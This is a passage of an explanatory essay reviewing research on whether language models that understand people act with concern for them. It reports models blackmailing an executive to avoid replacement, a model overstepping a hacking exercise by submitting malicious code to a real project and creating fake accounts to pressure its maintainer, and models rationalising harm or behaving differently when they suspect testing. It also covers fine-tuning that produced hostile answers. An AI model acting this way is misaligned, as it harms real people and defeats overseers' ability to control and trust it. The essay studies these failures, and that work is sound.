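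These emotion patterns don't show that the model has emotions of its own. They mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, not a lasting state. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character. To count as evidence of the model's own emotion, a pattern would have to follow the model's own history and circumstances in ways that the emotion concepts in human text can't fully explain. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that emotions in animals reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, which these patterns don't seem to do.

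The inherited patterns also include those for emotions that can lead people to do harm. In tests where an early version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, it did so 22 percent of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it.

### Predicting people by thinking as they do

Yudkowsky argued in a 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that predicting text can be much harder than writing it. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. A model that sees the product first has to factorise it to predict what follows. Since the task differs so much from being a person, he thought it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as people do.

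Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of training from human feedback, agreed with much of this in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. But he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking to work out what a human would say, or by producing the reasoning it predicts a human would give. To test this, researchers could ask a model to predict the end of a news story directly, or to predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the ending. If the second method gives better answers, the model has copied useful steps from human reasoning, and those steps work for the model for the same reason they work for people. Christiano thought each method was better in some ways, and he expected that an extremely powerful predictor would have almost no use for the human steps.

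Another commenter added that models have limited resources, so random mistakes aren't worth the effort of predicting. The simplest way to predict a person's systematic mistakes is often to run through the process that causes them.

Christiano was writing about reasoning, but we can apply the distinction to concern. A model might predict that the neighbour will offer the widow tea because neighbours in such novels usually do. Or it might go through something like the neighbour's thinking, which is that the widow is hiding her grief, being alone makes it worse, and a visit would help. In the second case, something that plays the role of concern produces the offer, and it could also produce sensible help in situations that no novel describes. But this would be the neighbour's concern, and it would operate only while the model was writing the neighbour. If a fraudster phoned the widow, the same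 model would go through the fraudster's thinking.

### Many characters, one of them chosen

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) starts from this variety of characters. According to the paper, a model learns during pretraining to simulate a huge range of personas, including real people, fictional characters and fictional AIs. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character. The model can therefore simulate decent characters as well as malicious and indifferent ones, and developers have to bring out the right one.

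Marks and colleagues discuss a strong version of this idea, in which each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose the model begins with three candidates: a kind character (80 percent), an openly callous one (18 percent) and a manipulator who is kind only until it can gain from cruelty (2 percent). The kind character and the manipulator would each give a patient reply 90 percent of the time, and the callous one 30 percent of the time. After three training examples of patient replies, the probabilities are about 97 percent for the kind character, 1 percent for the callous one and 2 percent for the manipulator. The kind character is still 40 times as likely as the manipulator, because both were equally likely to give patient replies.

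Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong, but it helps explain some odd results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, it also began to produce statements about wanting to harm humans. On the persona account, the model learned to imitate the kind of person who would sabotage a stranger's program, plausibly a malicious one. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for playing a bully in a school play and praising the child for bullying.

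They also report an experiment in which the user's message asked the model either to solve a harmless problem about dice or to plan the poisoning of a city's water supply, depending on an imaginary coin toss. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the result that led to the dice problem 88 percent of the time, and the other result 1 percent of the time. Across 50 variants, it generally favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model gave each result a probability of about 50 percent.

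For a fair coin, the base model's forecast has an average loss of 1 bit, compared with about 3.2 bits for the assistant's forecast in the poisoning example, counting only the heads and tails answers. Post-training had made the model's predictions less accurate by shifting them towards the outcome it preferred, a kind of distortion that pretraining penalises. The preference also appeared in the user's message, not just the Assistant's lines, so it is less confined to the character than the simplest version of the theory suggests. Avoiding a poisoning task may reflect a habit of refusing such requests more than concern for the people who would drink the water.

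Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. At one extreme, the model is an alien creature with its own goals that only plays the Assistant. At the other, it is like a computer's operating system, and only the characters it runs have goals. They also describe a possibility in between, where a model trained to keep users talking might switch between characters until it found one that held the user's attention. Such a system could exploit people even if every character it played meant well.

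### Does simulating people bring a wish to please them?

In the persona account, kindness is one option among many. Kaj Sotala suggested in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023) that it may arise more readily than that. He proposes that when we care about someone, we simulate what they would want and find the thought of their getting it rewarding. For example, Sotala has no interest in ball-jointed dolls, but he has a friend who collects them, and the thought of that friend enjoying a new one makes him happy.

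Sotala argues that we need the same kind of simulation for ordinary cooperation. Two people can pick up a table without discussing who takes which end because each can predict what the other would prefer. Caring also requires valuing the other person's satisfaction for its own sake. He suspects everyday simulation produces a weak form of this, since small favours for strangers often feel good. If so, an AI that understands people well enough to follow their instructions would already have most of what it needs to care about them.

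Sotala's own examples show that someone can predict another person without caring about them. He describes a despot and a servant who hate each other. To avoid punishment, the servant still has to predict what the despot wants, and the despot has to predict what the servant will do. People with strong psychopathic traits also tend to understand others without caring much about them. Unless simulating people also leads a system to care about them, getting better at it could just make the system more capable of manipulating them.

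He also concedes that people rely on the similarity of their brains when they simulate one another, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue. But he notes that some autistic people learn to understand others very well by building explicit models of them. That is a good reason to think that understanding doesn't require similar brains, but it doesn't show that understanding would bring the pull toward caring. A commenter also warned that kindness may feel simple to us only because we don't notice the complicated brain circuits that produce it.

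Post-training might make a model care about people, because it rewards answers that people like. But the model could come to value either that people get what they need or that they approve of its answers. These goals usually lead to the same answer, but they conflict when someone would rather hear flattery than the truth. The pessimist in Davis's dialogue expects training to produce systems that pursue approval. Sotala warns that even if training produced real care, the model might care about only one person or group.

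### What happens when reward replaces imitation?

Byrnes thinks that today's models behave fairly well because they imitate people, and that this protection won't last. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), he points out that an AI wouldn't achieve something impressive, such as founding a successful company, by chance. It would need some way of finding actions that work, and Byrnes sees only two practical ones. It can do what skilled humans would do in its place, or it can search for actions that achieve its goals.

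A system that imitates people also picks up their restraint, because most people aren't ruthless, but a system that searches for whatever works will also find methods a decent person would reject. If developers penalise the second kind of system for lying, it may learn only to avoid getting caught. Humans also search for what works, but evolution gave them social instincts that make other people's feelings matter to them. Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to write a reward that would do the same for an AI.

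Cohen and Hutter (2025) support the first half of this argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They examine six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, and explain why they think each one fails.

Byrnes uses made-up numbers for a difficult proof to illustrate how much of current models' ability comes from imitation. The chance that a model writes the proof correctly might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after training on human feedback and 30 percent after training on problems with checkable answers. In this example, pretraining raises the chance by a factor of 10⁴⁷, and the two later stages together raise it by a factor of 300.

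Even if those figures are right for ability, they may be wrong for values. A model has to learn an enormous amount to get from random letters to readable text, but it may need to learn very little to choose between a kind character and a cruel one. The insecure code experiments suggest that brief later training can greatly change how a model treats people, even if pretraining supplied nearly all of its skill.

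Byrnes worries about the effects of later training even if it changes the model only a little. Most kindness in human writing is sincere, so a model that learns from it starts with more sincere kindness than feigned. Human feedback can remove openly bad behaviour without changing that ratio. Training on checkable tasks then rewards success by whatever means, and Byrnes expects this to make feigned kindness more common.

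If language models continue to rely on imitation, he expects them never to get far beyond human knowledge, so developers will reach superintelligence with some other, reward-driven kind of system. If language models do reach it, he expects that to be because developers have made them much more reward-driven. He concludes that the protection is lost in both cases. His forecast about the limits of language models is the least secure part of this argument, but the second case doesn't depend on it.

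A commenter objected that imitation might copy both the way humans invent things and the social instincts that restrain people. Byrnes replied by imagining millions of models sealed in a box for thousands of years. To make progress, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks they would have to keep the ones that achieved their goals, so the influence of human text would fade with each century. This is a good reason to expect that influence to weaken, but it doesn't show that the goals must be ruthless. For thousands of years, human societies have also kept the ideas that worked, and most people still have some concern for one another.

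### Taking part instead of watching

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, also think that human values don't go deep enough in current models, but want to change pretraining itself. They argue that people acquire empathy, trust and reciprocity by taking part in relationships, whereas a model in pretraining only observes other people's conversations. Developers add values after the model has acquired most of its skills.

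Aydin and colleagues propose rewriting the training text as the experience of a single "I". A model would learn to predict an account by someone sitting down to read *Moby Dick*, instead of the bare text of the novel. It would learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. The material would start with simple definitions of honesty and lead up to hard dilemmas in medicine and law. Existing models would do most of the rewriting. Aydin and colleagues hope this would tie values so closely to knowledge that the values would be hard to remove, but they report no experiment.

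This probably wouldn't count as taking part. The model would still be predicting a script, and the "I" in it would be another character. The grandfather couldn't notice that the model had misunderstood him or feel hurt by what it said, whereas the six-year-olds who took drama lessons had other children who reacted to them. Post-training comes closer to taking part, since the model is rewarded for its own answers. But Byrnes worries about reward, so taking part could make a model's values worse as well as better.

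The proposal might still work for a different reason. If most of the text described the same decent "I", that character could become the model's default, as the persona account would predict. Much would then depend on what the character learned. In one of Aydin and colleagues' sample dialogues, the grandfather says, "If you're kind to others, they'll be kind to you". That teaches kindness as a way to get kindness back, and a model that learned it too well might stop being kind to people who had nothing to offer in return.

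### What would tell these views apart?

| View | Observation that would support it | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The actress argument | In unfamiliar situations, kindness gives way to aims that no human character would have | Kindness holds up in unfamiliar situations, and failures look like human failings |
| Thinking via human steps | Working through a caring person's reasoning leads to better help than predicting the reply directly | Removing or changing that reasoning makes no difference to the help |
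| Persona selection | A little evidence about the Assistant's character changes how it treats people in unrelated tasks | The same goals persist whichever character the model plays |
| Preference fulfilment | Base models that predict people's wishes better also act more to satisfy them | Better prediction leaves their treatment of people unchanged, or makes them more manipulative |
| Byrnes's argument | Among equally able models, those with more reward-based training treat people more callously | Models with heavy reward-based training stay considerate when exploiting people would pay and nobody could find out |
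| Model raising | First-person text produces values that are harder to remove than the same lessons in ordinary text | The two kinds of text produce equally fragile values |

Some of this evidence already exists, but the two sides interpret it differently. Yudkowsky and Soares have cited models that cheat on coding tasks, flatter users or praise Hitler as signs of alien drives. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* replies that all of these behaviours are distinctly human. That seems right, and it fits the persona account well. But an actress who plays humans would also fail in human ways, so the reply does little to refute the actress argument.

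The pessimist in Davis's dialogue doubts that any safe test would help. A con man may return a borrowed five dollars so that you will lend him more, and a scheming AI might behave well for the same reason. This is a fair warning against relying on good behaviour in easy cases. But if good behaviour isn't evidence against hidden indifference, anyone who claims a model is indifferent needs other evidence, such as its internal activity or what it does when it has no reason to think it is being checked.

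The preference fulfilment hypothesis needs tests on base models, because developers have already trained assistants to be helpful. The base model in the coin experiment showed no preference for the harmless task, but this isn't evidence against the hypothesis. A fair coin lands on each side half the time, so pretraining would have removed any such preference from the model's forecast. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to give a base model a choice that affects someone.

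## Do models that understand people act with concern for them?

Researchers can't yet tell whether a language model feels anything for people, but they can observe what it does when someone's welfare is at stake. Judged by its behaviour, a model acts with concern if it protects people's welfare without being prompted, even when that means doing its task less well, and does so across different settings.

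Suppose a company uses a model to sell funeral insurance by email, and a widow's replies show that she has confused the policy with her husband's pension. The model's instructions don't mention confused customers. Acting with concern would mean explaining the mistake and probably losing the sale. The explanation would be much weaker evidence of concern if the model gave it only after someone asked whether the sale was fair. It would also be weaker evidence if the model corrected her by email but ignored the same confusion when processing her payments.

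A model could pass this test by following a rule about customers, or because it suspects it is being tested. Researchers can partly separate these explanations from concern by changing only the facts about the person. Someone who cares about others will act differently when they learn that a real person would get hurt.

### What do models understand about people?

In the Sally-Anne task, a standard test of theory of mind for children, Sally hides a marble and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child is asked where Sally will look for it. A harder version asks what one character thinks another believes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the harder version in its original wording but sometimes failed when it was reworded. In a similar task, other researchers changed the container to a transparent bag. A model that has only read about transparent bags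 may miss that anyone looking at one knows what is inside.

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Lack Core Features of Theory of Mind*, looked for signs that GPT-4o uses a causal model of other minds, meaning a consistent account of how mental states produce behaviour. They did not find the expected signs and concluded that GPT-4o's social skill comes from something else. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on more than 8,000 items covering 46 kinds of task, and found uneven results with persistent weaknesses. In another test, described in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), even strong models did worse than people, especially on false beliefs.

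Some of these weaknesses may be gone in the much stronger models released since GPT-5.1. Even a model that fails a puzzle about marbles can have learned a lot about what is good or bad for people.

In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested for that knowledge more directly. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They gave it short scenarios, such as eating a sour apple or a laundry detergent pod, that crowdworkers had ranked by pleasantness. Then they found the direction along which the lists varied most and used each scenario's position along it to predict which of two scenarios was more pleasant.

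The prediction was right 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Nobody had trained the embedding model to make this distinction. An older model, BERT-large, scored 74.6 percent after training on all the labelled examples. With 300 directions instead of one, the best accuracy rose to about 82 percent.

The scenarios' writers designed them to differ in pleasantness, so it is less surprising that the method found pleasantness to be the main difference. The rankings also reflect what crowdworkers thought a typical American would enjoy, which is only part of wellbeing. Still, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for moral concepts. Models already distinguish several kinds of moral concern after pretraining, and post-training only changes how they represent these distinctions.

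Freire and colleagues still needed human labels to tell which end of their direction was pleasant. This comes from the statistical method, but it also illustrates the limits of the finding, since a system can separate good outcomes for people from bad ones without favouring either.

### What happens when the target is a real person?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. It went beyond the exercise, submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations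 in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The fake accounts made sense only as a way to influence someone who would respond to apparent demand from other people. The model had some understanding of how people behave and used it against the person it targeted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the model would have stopped if it had known more about the maintainer. During a long task, the model writes summaries of its own progress. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation that could harm nobody or asked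 it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

With about four additions, the model said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But it still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions.

The model attacked in every run when told that a real person would be the victim. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, though they were concerned that it attacked at all. On this task, the model responded much more to a rule than to a person's welfare.

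The model often said that the maintainer was simulated. Its best defence is that if it really believed this, attacking wouldn't show indifference to anyone. But Järviniemi and colleagues judged many of its reasons invalid. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers who use such assistants have the same file. Every clearly invalid reason favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer such reasons, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to complete the task.

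Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 percent of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Someone who cared about the maintainer and wasn't sure whether he was real would at least have considered the question.

### Do newer models show more concern?

The researchers also put eight models through 100 other simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

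| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
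| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but OpenAI's newer models attacked more. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but the reasons it gave were mostly practical obstacles. It might have gone further if the attack had been easier, so its lack of attempts is poor evidence of concern.

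Anthropic's newer models may have made fewer attacks because they care more about staying within limits and avoiding harm, or because they are better at recognising a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the fall in attacks to better values.

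GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt, although the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

We can't tell even from the reasons in the last column whether a model held back for people's sake. The researchers put "outside the task" and "harmful" in one category, but only the second refers to anyone's welfare. In the only excerpt they print of Opus 5 declining to attack, the model calls the attack "categorically out of scope". If an employee leaves a stranger's savings alone because company policy forbids taking them, he behaves well, but we wouldn't infer that he cares about the stranger.

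### Can training change how a model treats people without changing what it knows?

The hacking exercises show that models, as released by their developers, can understand people without acting with concern for them. In other experiments, training models on insecure code, which hardly involves people, changed how the models treated people.

Betley and colleagues first reported this result in 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes it together with later experiments. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further, on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a program, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

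The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers, such as harmful advice or claims that AI should enslave humans, 20 percent of the time, up from zero before the training. It suggested that a bored user look for expired medicines that would make them feel woozy, and that a user fed up with their husband hire a killer. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50 percent in the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models.

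Neither training on secure code nor training a model to stop refusing harmful requests caused the effect. Training on flawed code didn't cause it either when users had asked for flawed code, so Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the assistant seems to have, which fits the persona account.

Other training data can have a similar effect. Betley and colleagues produced it with lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to be evil. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to about 41 percent. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), summarizing later work, says the effect can also arise when models learn to cheat for reward, including in a developer's real training process.

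These results suggest that a model can lose concern for people without losing its knowledge of them. The examples of flawed code contained almost no information about people, so they seem unlikely to have removed what the model knew about boredom or marriage. The model's answers still addressed the users' situations. But Betley and colleagues didn't compare the model's theory of mind before and after the training, which would have tested this directly.

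In the financial advice experiment, the researchers extracted a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty from the original model. When they added it to the misaligned model, that model's rate of misaligned answers fell from about 41 percent to between 21 and 24 percent. The misaligned model must have kept enough of the original's internal organisation for the pattern to work. This is some evidence that it still distinguished honesty from dishonesty, though it behaved as if honesty mattered less.

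The change is also incomplete. GPT-4o still gave answers without obvious hostility most of the time. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varies a lot between questions, and that they could use the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would bring it out. What a model learned earlier therefore seems to influence where its behaviour goes wrong.

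This unevenness is why it matters that concern holds across settings. Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when a question's format resembled the training examples. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which apparent cures, such as mixing in harmless data or training on it afterwards, removed the misalignment on general tests but not on prompts that resembled the original training. A model can therefore look considerate in every ordinary conversation and still be hostile in a setting nobody tested.

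### Can a model become callous and stay perceptive?

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, tried to reproduce the human pattern of intact understanding and reduced concern in Llama-3.3-70B. They found patterns of internal activity that distinguished manipulative, self-centred answers from kind ones, then strengthened three of them while the model filled in questionnaires and judged imaginary situations.

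On a scale from 1 to 5, the model's callousness rose from 1.77 to 3.73, while its cognitive empathy fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. It also became more willing to report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage (from 2 to 4), but no more willing to let a colleague take the blame. These results resemble the evidence on psychopathic traits in people.

However, both empathy scores come from the model's descriptions of itself, so the cognitive empathy score doesn't show that it could still read people well. The paper's effect size for behaviour in the imaginary situations, 10.62 standard deviations, is so large because it compares the change with the tiny variation between five repeated runs of one model. The change itself was less than 0.8 points on a five-point scale. When the researchers weakened the patterns instead, the model approved of pointless harm in 40 percent of moral dilemmas, up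 from 20 percent, so some of the changes may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

The model could also have copied a stereotype. When Berg and Lulla simply told it to play a Machiavellian character, it rated itself at the maximum for callousness and higher than before on cognitive empathy (4.27). Machiavellian people aren't unusually good at theory of mind, so this character is closer to the brilliant manipulator of fiction than to real Machiavellians.

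In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on personality questionnaires designed to measure Dark Triad traits in people. As few as 36 questionnaire items significantly changed the models' behaviour on other tests. The models can't have learned what a callous person is like from so few examples, so they must have drawn on something they had already learned from human text.

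### What about kindness and generosity?

Assistants usually treat people well in ordinary conversation. Before the narrow training, neither GPT-4o nor Llama gave any misaligned answers in these tests, including to the user who was fed up with their husband. Claude's "loving" pattern became active before its replies in all of Anthropic's test conversations. These results count in the models' favour, and kind replies help people who need comfort. But in a conversation, the kind reply is usually also the one that completes the task. A more informative test would look at how a model treats a distressed person who gets in the way of its instructions.

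Economic games seem to fill this gap by requiring players to give something up to help someone else. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. Because the second player can't retaliate, researchers often take generous offers as a sign of altruism, though people may also give to look fair. In the version in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), a model has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none.

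A model's generosity in this game is easy to change. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) warns that small differences in wording can affect the results and that many studies overlook the general instructions a model receives before the game. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before answering gave away more after researchers induced something like sadness in them, while other models changed less consistently. The paper treats this as a shift toward human behavior. But sad people may give to cheer themselves up, as Cialdini argued against Batson, so the extra giving wouldn't be clear evidence of concern even in people.

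The larger problem is that the model loses nothing by sharing, since it can't spend the dollars, and nobody receives them. A model that has read thousands of accounts of people splitting money fairly can simply predict a fair split. The game would be a better test if the model had to give up something it needed to complete its task, such as computing time, and if doing so helped a person with a real problem.

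### How much comes from post-training?

If base models already acted with concern for people, that would support the idea that learning to predict people leads to some care for them. If only assistants did, most of the credit would go to the further training developers use to turn base models into assistants.

The evidence suggests that base models behave more like ordinary people, with their mixed motives, than post-trained models do. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models almost always matched human behaviour better than their post-trained versions did. In Alibaba's Qwen models, this gap grew with each generation. An assistant's good manners are therefore partly a departure from what people would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) found that the type of post-training sometimes affects how a model balances what is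 right against its predictions of what people will do.

But post-training doesn't always push towards concern. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compared what models judged to be right with what they chose when the wrong option would benefit them. In the base version of OLMo-3, an open model, the incentive widened the gap between judgment and action by 0.017 on a probability scale. The gap remained after post-training. One stage of post-training, which trains the model to give answers that raters prefer, made it more likely to choose the advantageous option when nothing was at stake. These effects are small, and the researchers don't treat the base model's figure as directly comparable with those of the post-trained versions, because they could test the base model only by having it continue plain text.

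Base models can also become hostile. Betley and colleagues trained the base version of a Qwen coding model on flawed code. It then answered every question with more code, so they placed their questions inside the code for a small web application. In that format, the base model often gave misaligned answers, and did so more often than the post-trained version. Post-training therefore isn't necessary for emergent misalignment, and it may have given this model some protection.

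Testing a base model for concern is harder than testing it for hostility. A researcher could have it continue the story of the insurance seller and the widow and see whether the seller explains the widow's mistake to her, but the result would depend on what the opening pages suggested about him. The researcher could vary those pages and measure how often the seller puts the widow first when they reveal little about his character. That rate would show the model's default tendency, and comparing it with what human authors write would show whether the model is kinder than its sources.

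## Does changing what a model reads change how it treats people?

Psychologists can't control what a person reads for twenty years, so they can't easily separate the effects of a lifetime of novels from those of education, vocabulary and temperament. AI researchers can train several copies of a language model in the same way except for some of the text, then compare how the copies behave. Several teams did this in 2026, mostly with synthetic documents, which an AI writes as training data.

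If the copies behave differently, the text probably changed something in them, but it can be hard to tell what. Suppose the new text makes the model that sells funeral insurance more likely to correct the widow's mistake. It may have learned how AIs act: if the AI assistants in its training text correct customers' mistakes, it will tend to write what such an assistant would write. It may instead have learned something about people, such as that customers who seem confused usually are. Or it may have acquired something like concern, so that the harm to the widow directly affects what it does.

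A model's beliefs about AIs and about people are both learned expectations, and either can lead it to act kindly without the person's welfare playing any part. In easy cases this looks the same as concern, but the two should differ when the expectation changes. A model that relies on its expectations of AI assistants is likely to become less kind when it plays another character. A model that relies on its expectations of customers is likely to become less kind to one with a record of fraud, even if she is about to lose her savings. If the model is concerned for her, its kindness should depend more on how much she stands to lose.

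### Documents about good and bad AIs

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models that are small by current standards, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each model was trained to predict about 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, then 50 billion more from selected documents in a later stage called midtraining.

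The models were trained on different text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with text about hostile science fiction machines such as HAL 9000, which removed about 9 percent of the pretraining text. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These documents made up about 1 percent of the total and included news articles, research papers, film plots and science fiction.

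The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it questions with two possible answers. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' stated goals or be secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions. Another 1,503 questions came from a textbook on AI safety, and the researchers wrote no documents for those.

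| What the model read about AI | Bad choices in scenarios the documents covered | Bad choices in textbook scenarios | Bad choices in covered scenarios after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Web text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Web text plus documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Web text plus documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |

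(In the last column, the model also had an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.)

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the added documents often showed an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it, while the filtered text rarely showed an AI facing such a choice.

The harm from the bad examples is harder to judge, because a model that guessed would choose badly half the time. Scores of 45 and 51 percent could partly reflect small models that often had no clear preference. But when the researchers added the documents about bad AIs only in the last 1 percent of the base model's training, the model chose badly 74 percent of the time, well above chance.

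The models also saw thousands of documents for each covered scenario, so they could have learned the expected answers. The textbook results make that less worrying, because good examples helped there too. Still, the same AI model wrote both sets of questions, so they may resemble each other in ways that real situations wouldn't.

All four models then had the same post-training, which included more than two million example conversations. The model with good examples kept its advantage. The model with bad examples ended up making better choices than the one with ordinary text, perhaps because early exposure to bad conduct made that conduct easier to target in post-training. But models that got the bad examples late still chose badly about 42 percent of the time after post-training, compared with 34 percent for the model with ordinary text.

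These results are good evidence that text about AIs changes what a model expects an AI to do. They provide little evidence about concern for people, because most of the questions involve deception, power and obedience to developers, and nobody's welfare depends directly on the answer. A personality test came closer to measuring concern. In one item, a human asks the AI whether it would be all right to destroy a woman's business as revenge. Before post-training, the model trained with good examples scored lower on psychopathy and Machiavellianism than the model trained with ordinary text, but post-training removed most of the differences in these traits.

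### Does the effect reach realistic situations?

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same idea on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AIs, another on the same number about bad AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but left out safety training, which could have hidden the documents' effect.

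On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents had similar effects on most tests, and the copies with either kind did at least as well as the copy with neither. When the copies worked as agents, carrying out tasks instead of only answering questions, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

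One of the conversation tests presents difficult trade-offs in areas such as health, education and law, and scores answers partly on concern for long-term outcomes and respect for people's ability to make their own decisions. The copy that had read about bad AIs did better on this test than the copy that had read about good ones, but worse on a blackmail test.

Models don't seem to simply copy the AIs they read about, since the bad examples would then have done harm on both tests. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make questions of good conduct more salient to a model, so that it learns desirable behaviour more efficiently in later training. That would also fit Tice and colleagues' finding that a model given bad examples early on improved so much in post-training. A document about a bad AI doesn't necessarily push a model towards bad behaviour in the way that *The Birth of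 a Nation* seems to have pushed some of its audience towards what it glorified.

OpenAI used only 340 million tokens of one kind of document, so other texts or larger amounts might work better. But the study is a strong reason not to treat a low score on Tice and colleagues' questions as a sign that a model will treat people well.

### Stories about admirable AIs

Anthropic had a practical reason to study stories. In its blackmail test, Claude models often threatened to reveal the affair of a man who planned to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) came to think that the models' safety training hadn't covered situations like this. They thought Claude was treating the test as the opening of a dramatic story and falling back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, much of it probably from science fiction.

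They found support for this in a related test, in which the AI could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly much more often when the AI in the scenario had a random name instead of "Claude". So its good conduct depended partly on which character it was playing, as the persona selection account predicts. This counts against the idea that safety training had given the whole model a concern for people, though the Claude character alone may have had something like concern.

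The researchers then had a model write stories about an AI that acts in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The stories were openly fictional and weren't designed around the test situations. When the researchers trained a model on a large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on such stories, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

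This figure doesn't show how much the stories contributed, because the model also read explanatory documents. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to those documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. If the rate were 30 percent with the documents alone, for example, adding the stories would lower it to between 10 and 23 percent.

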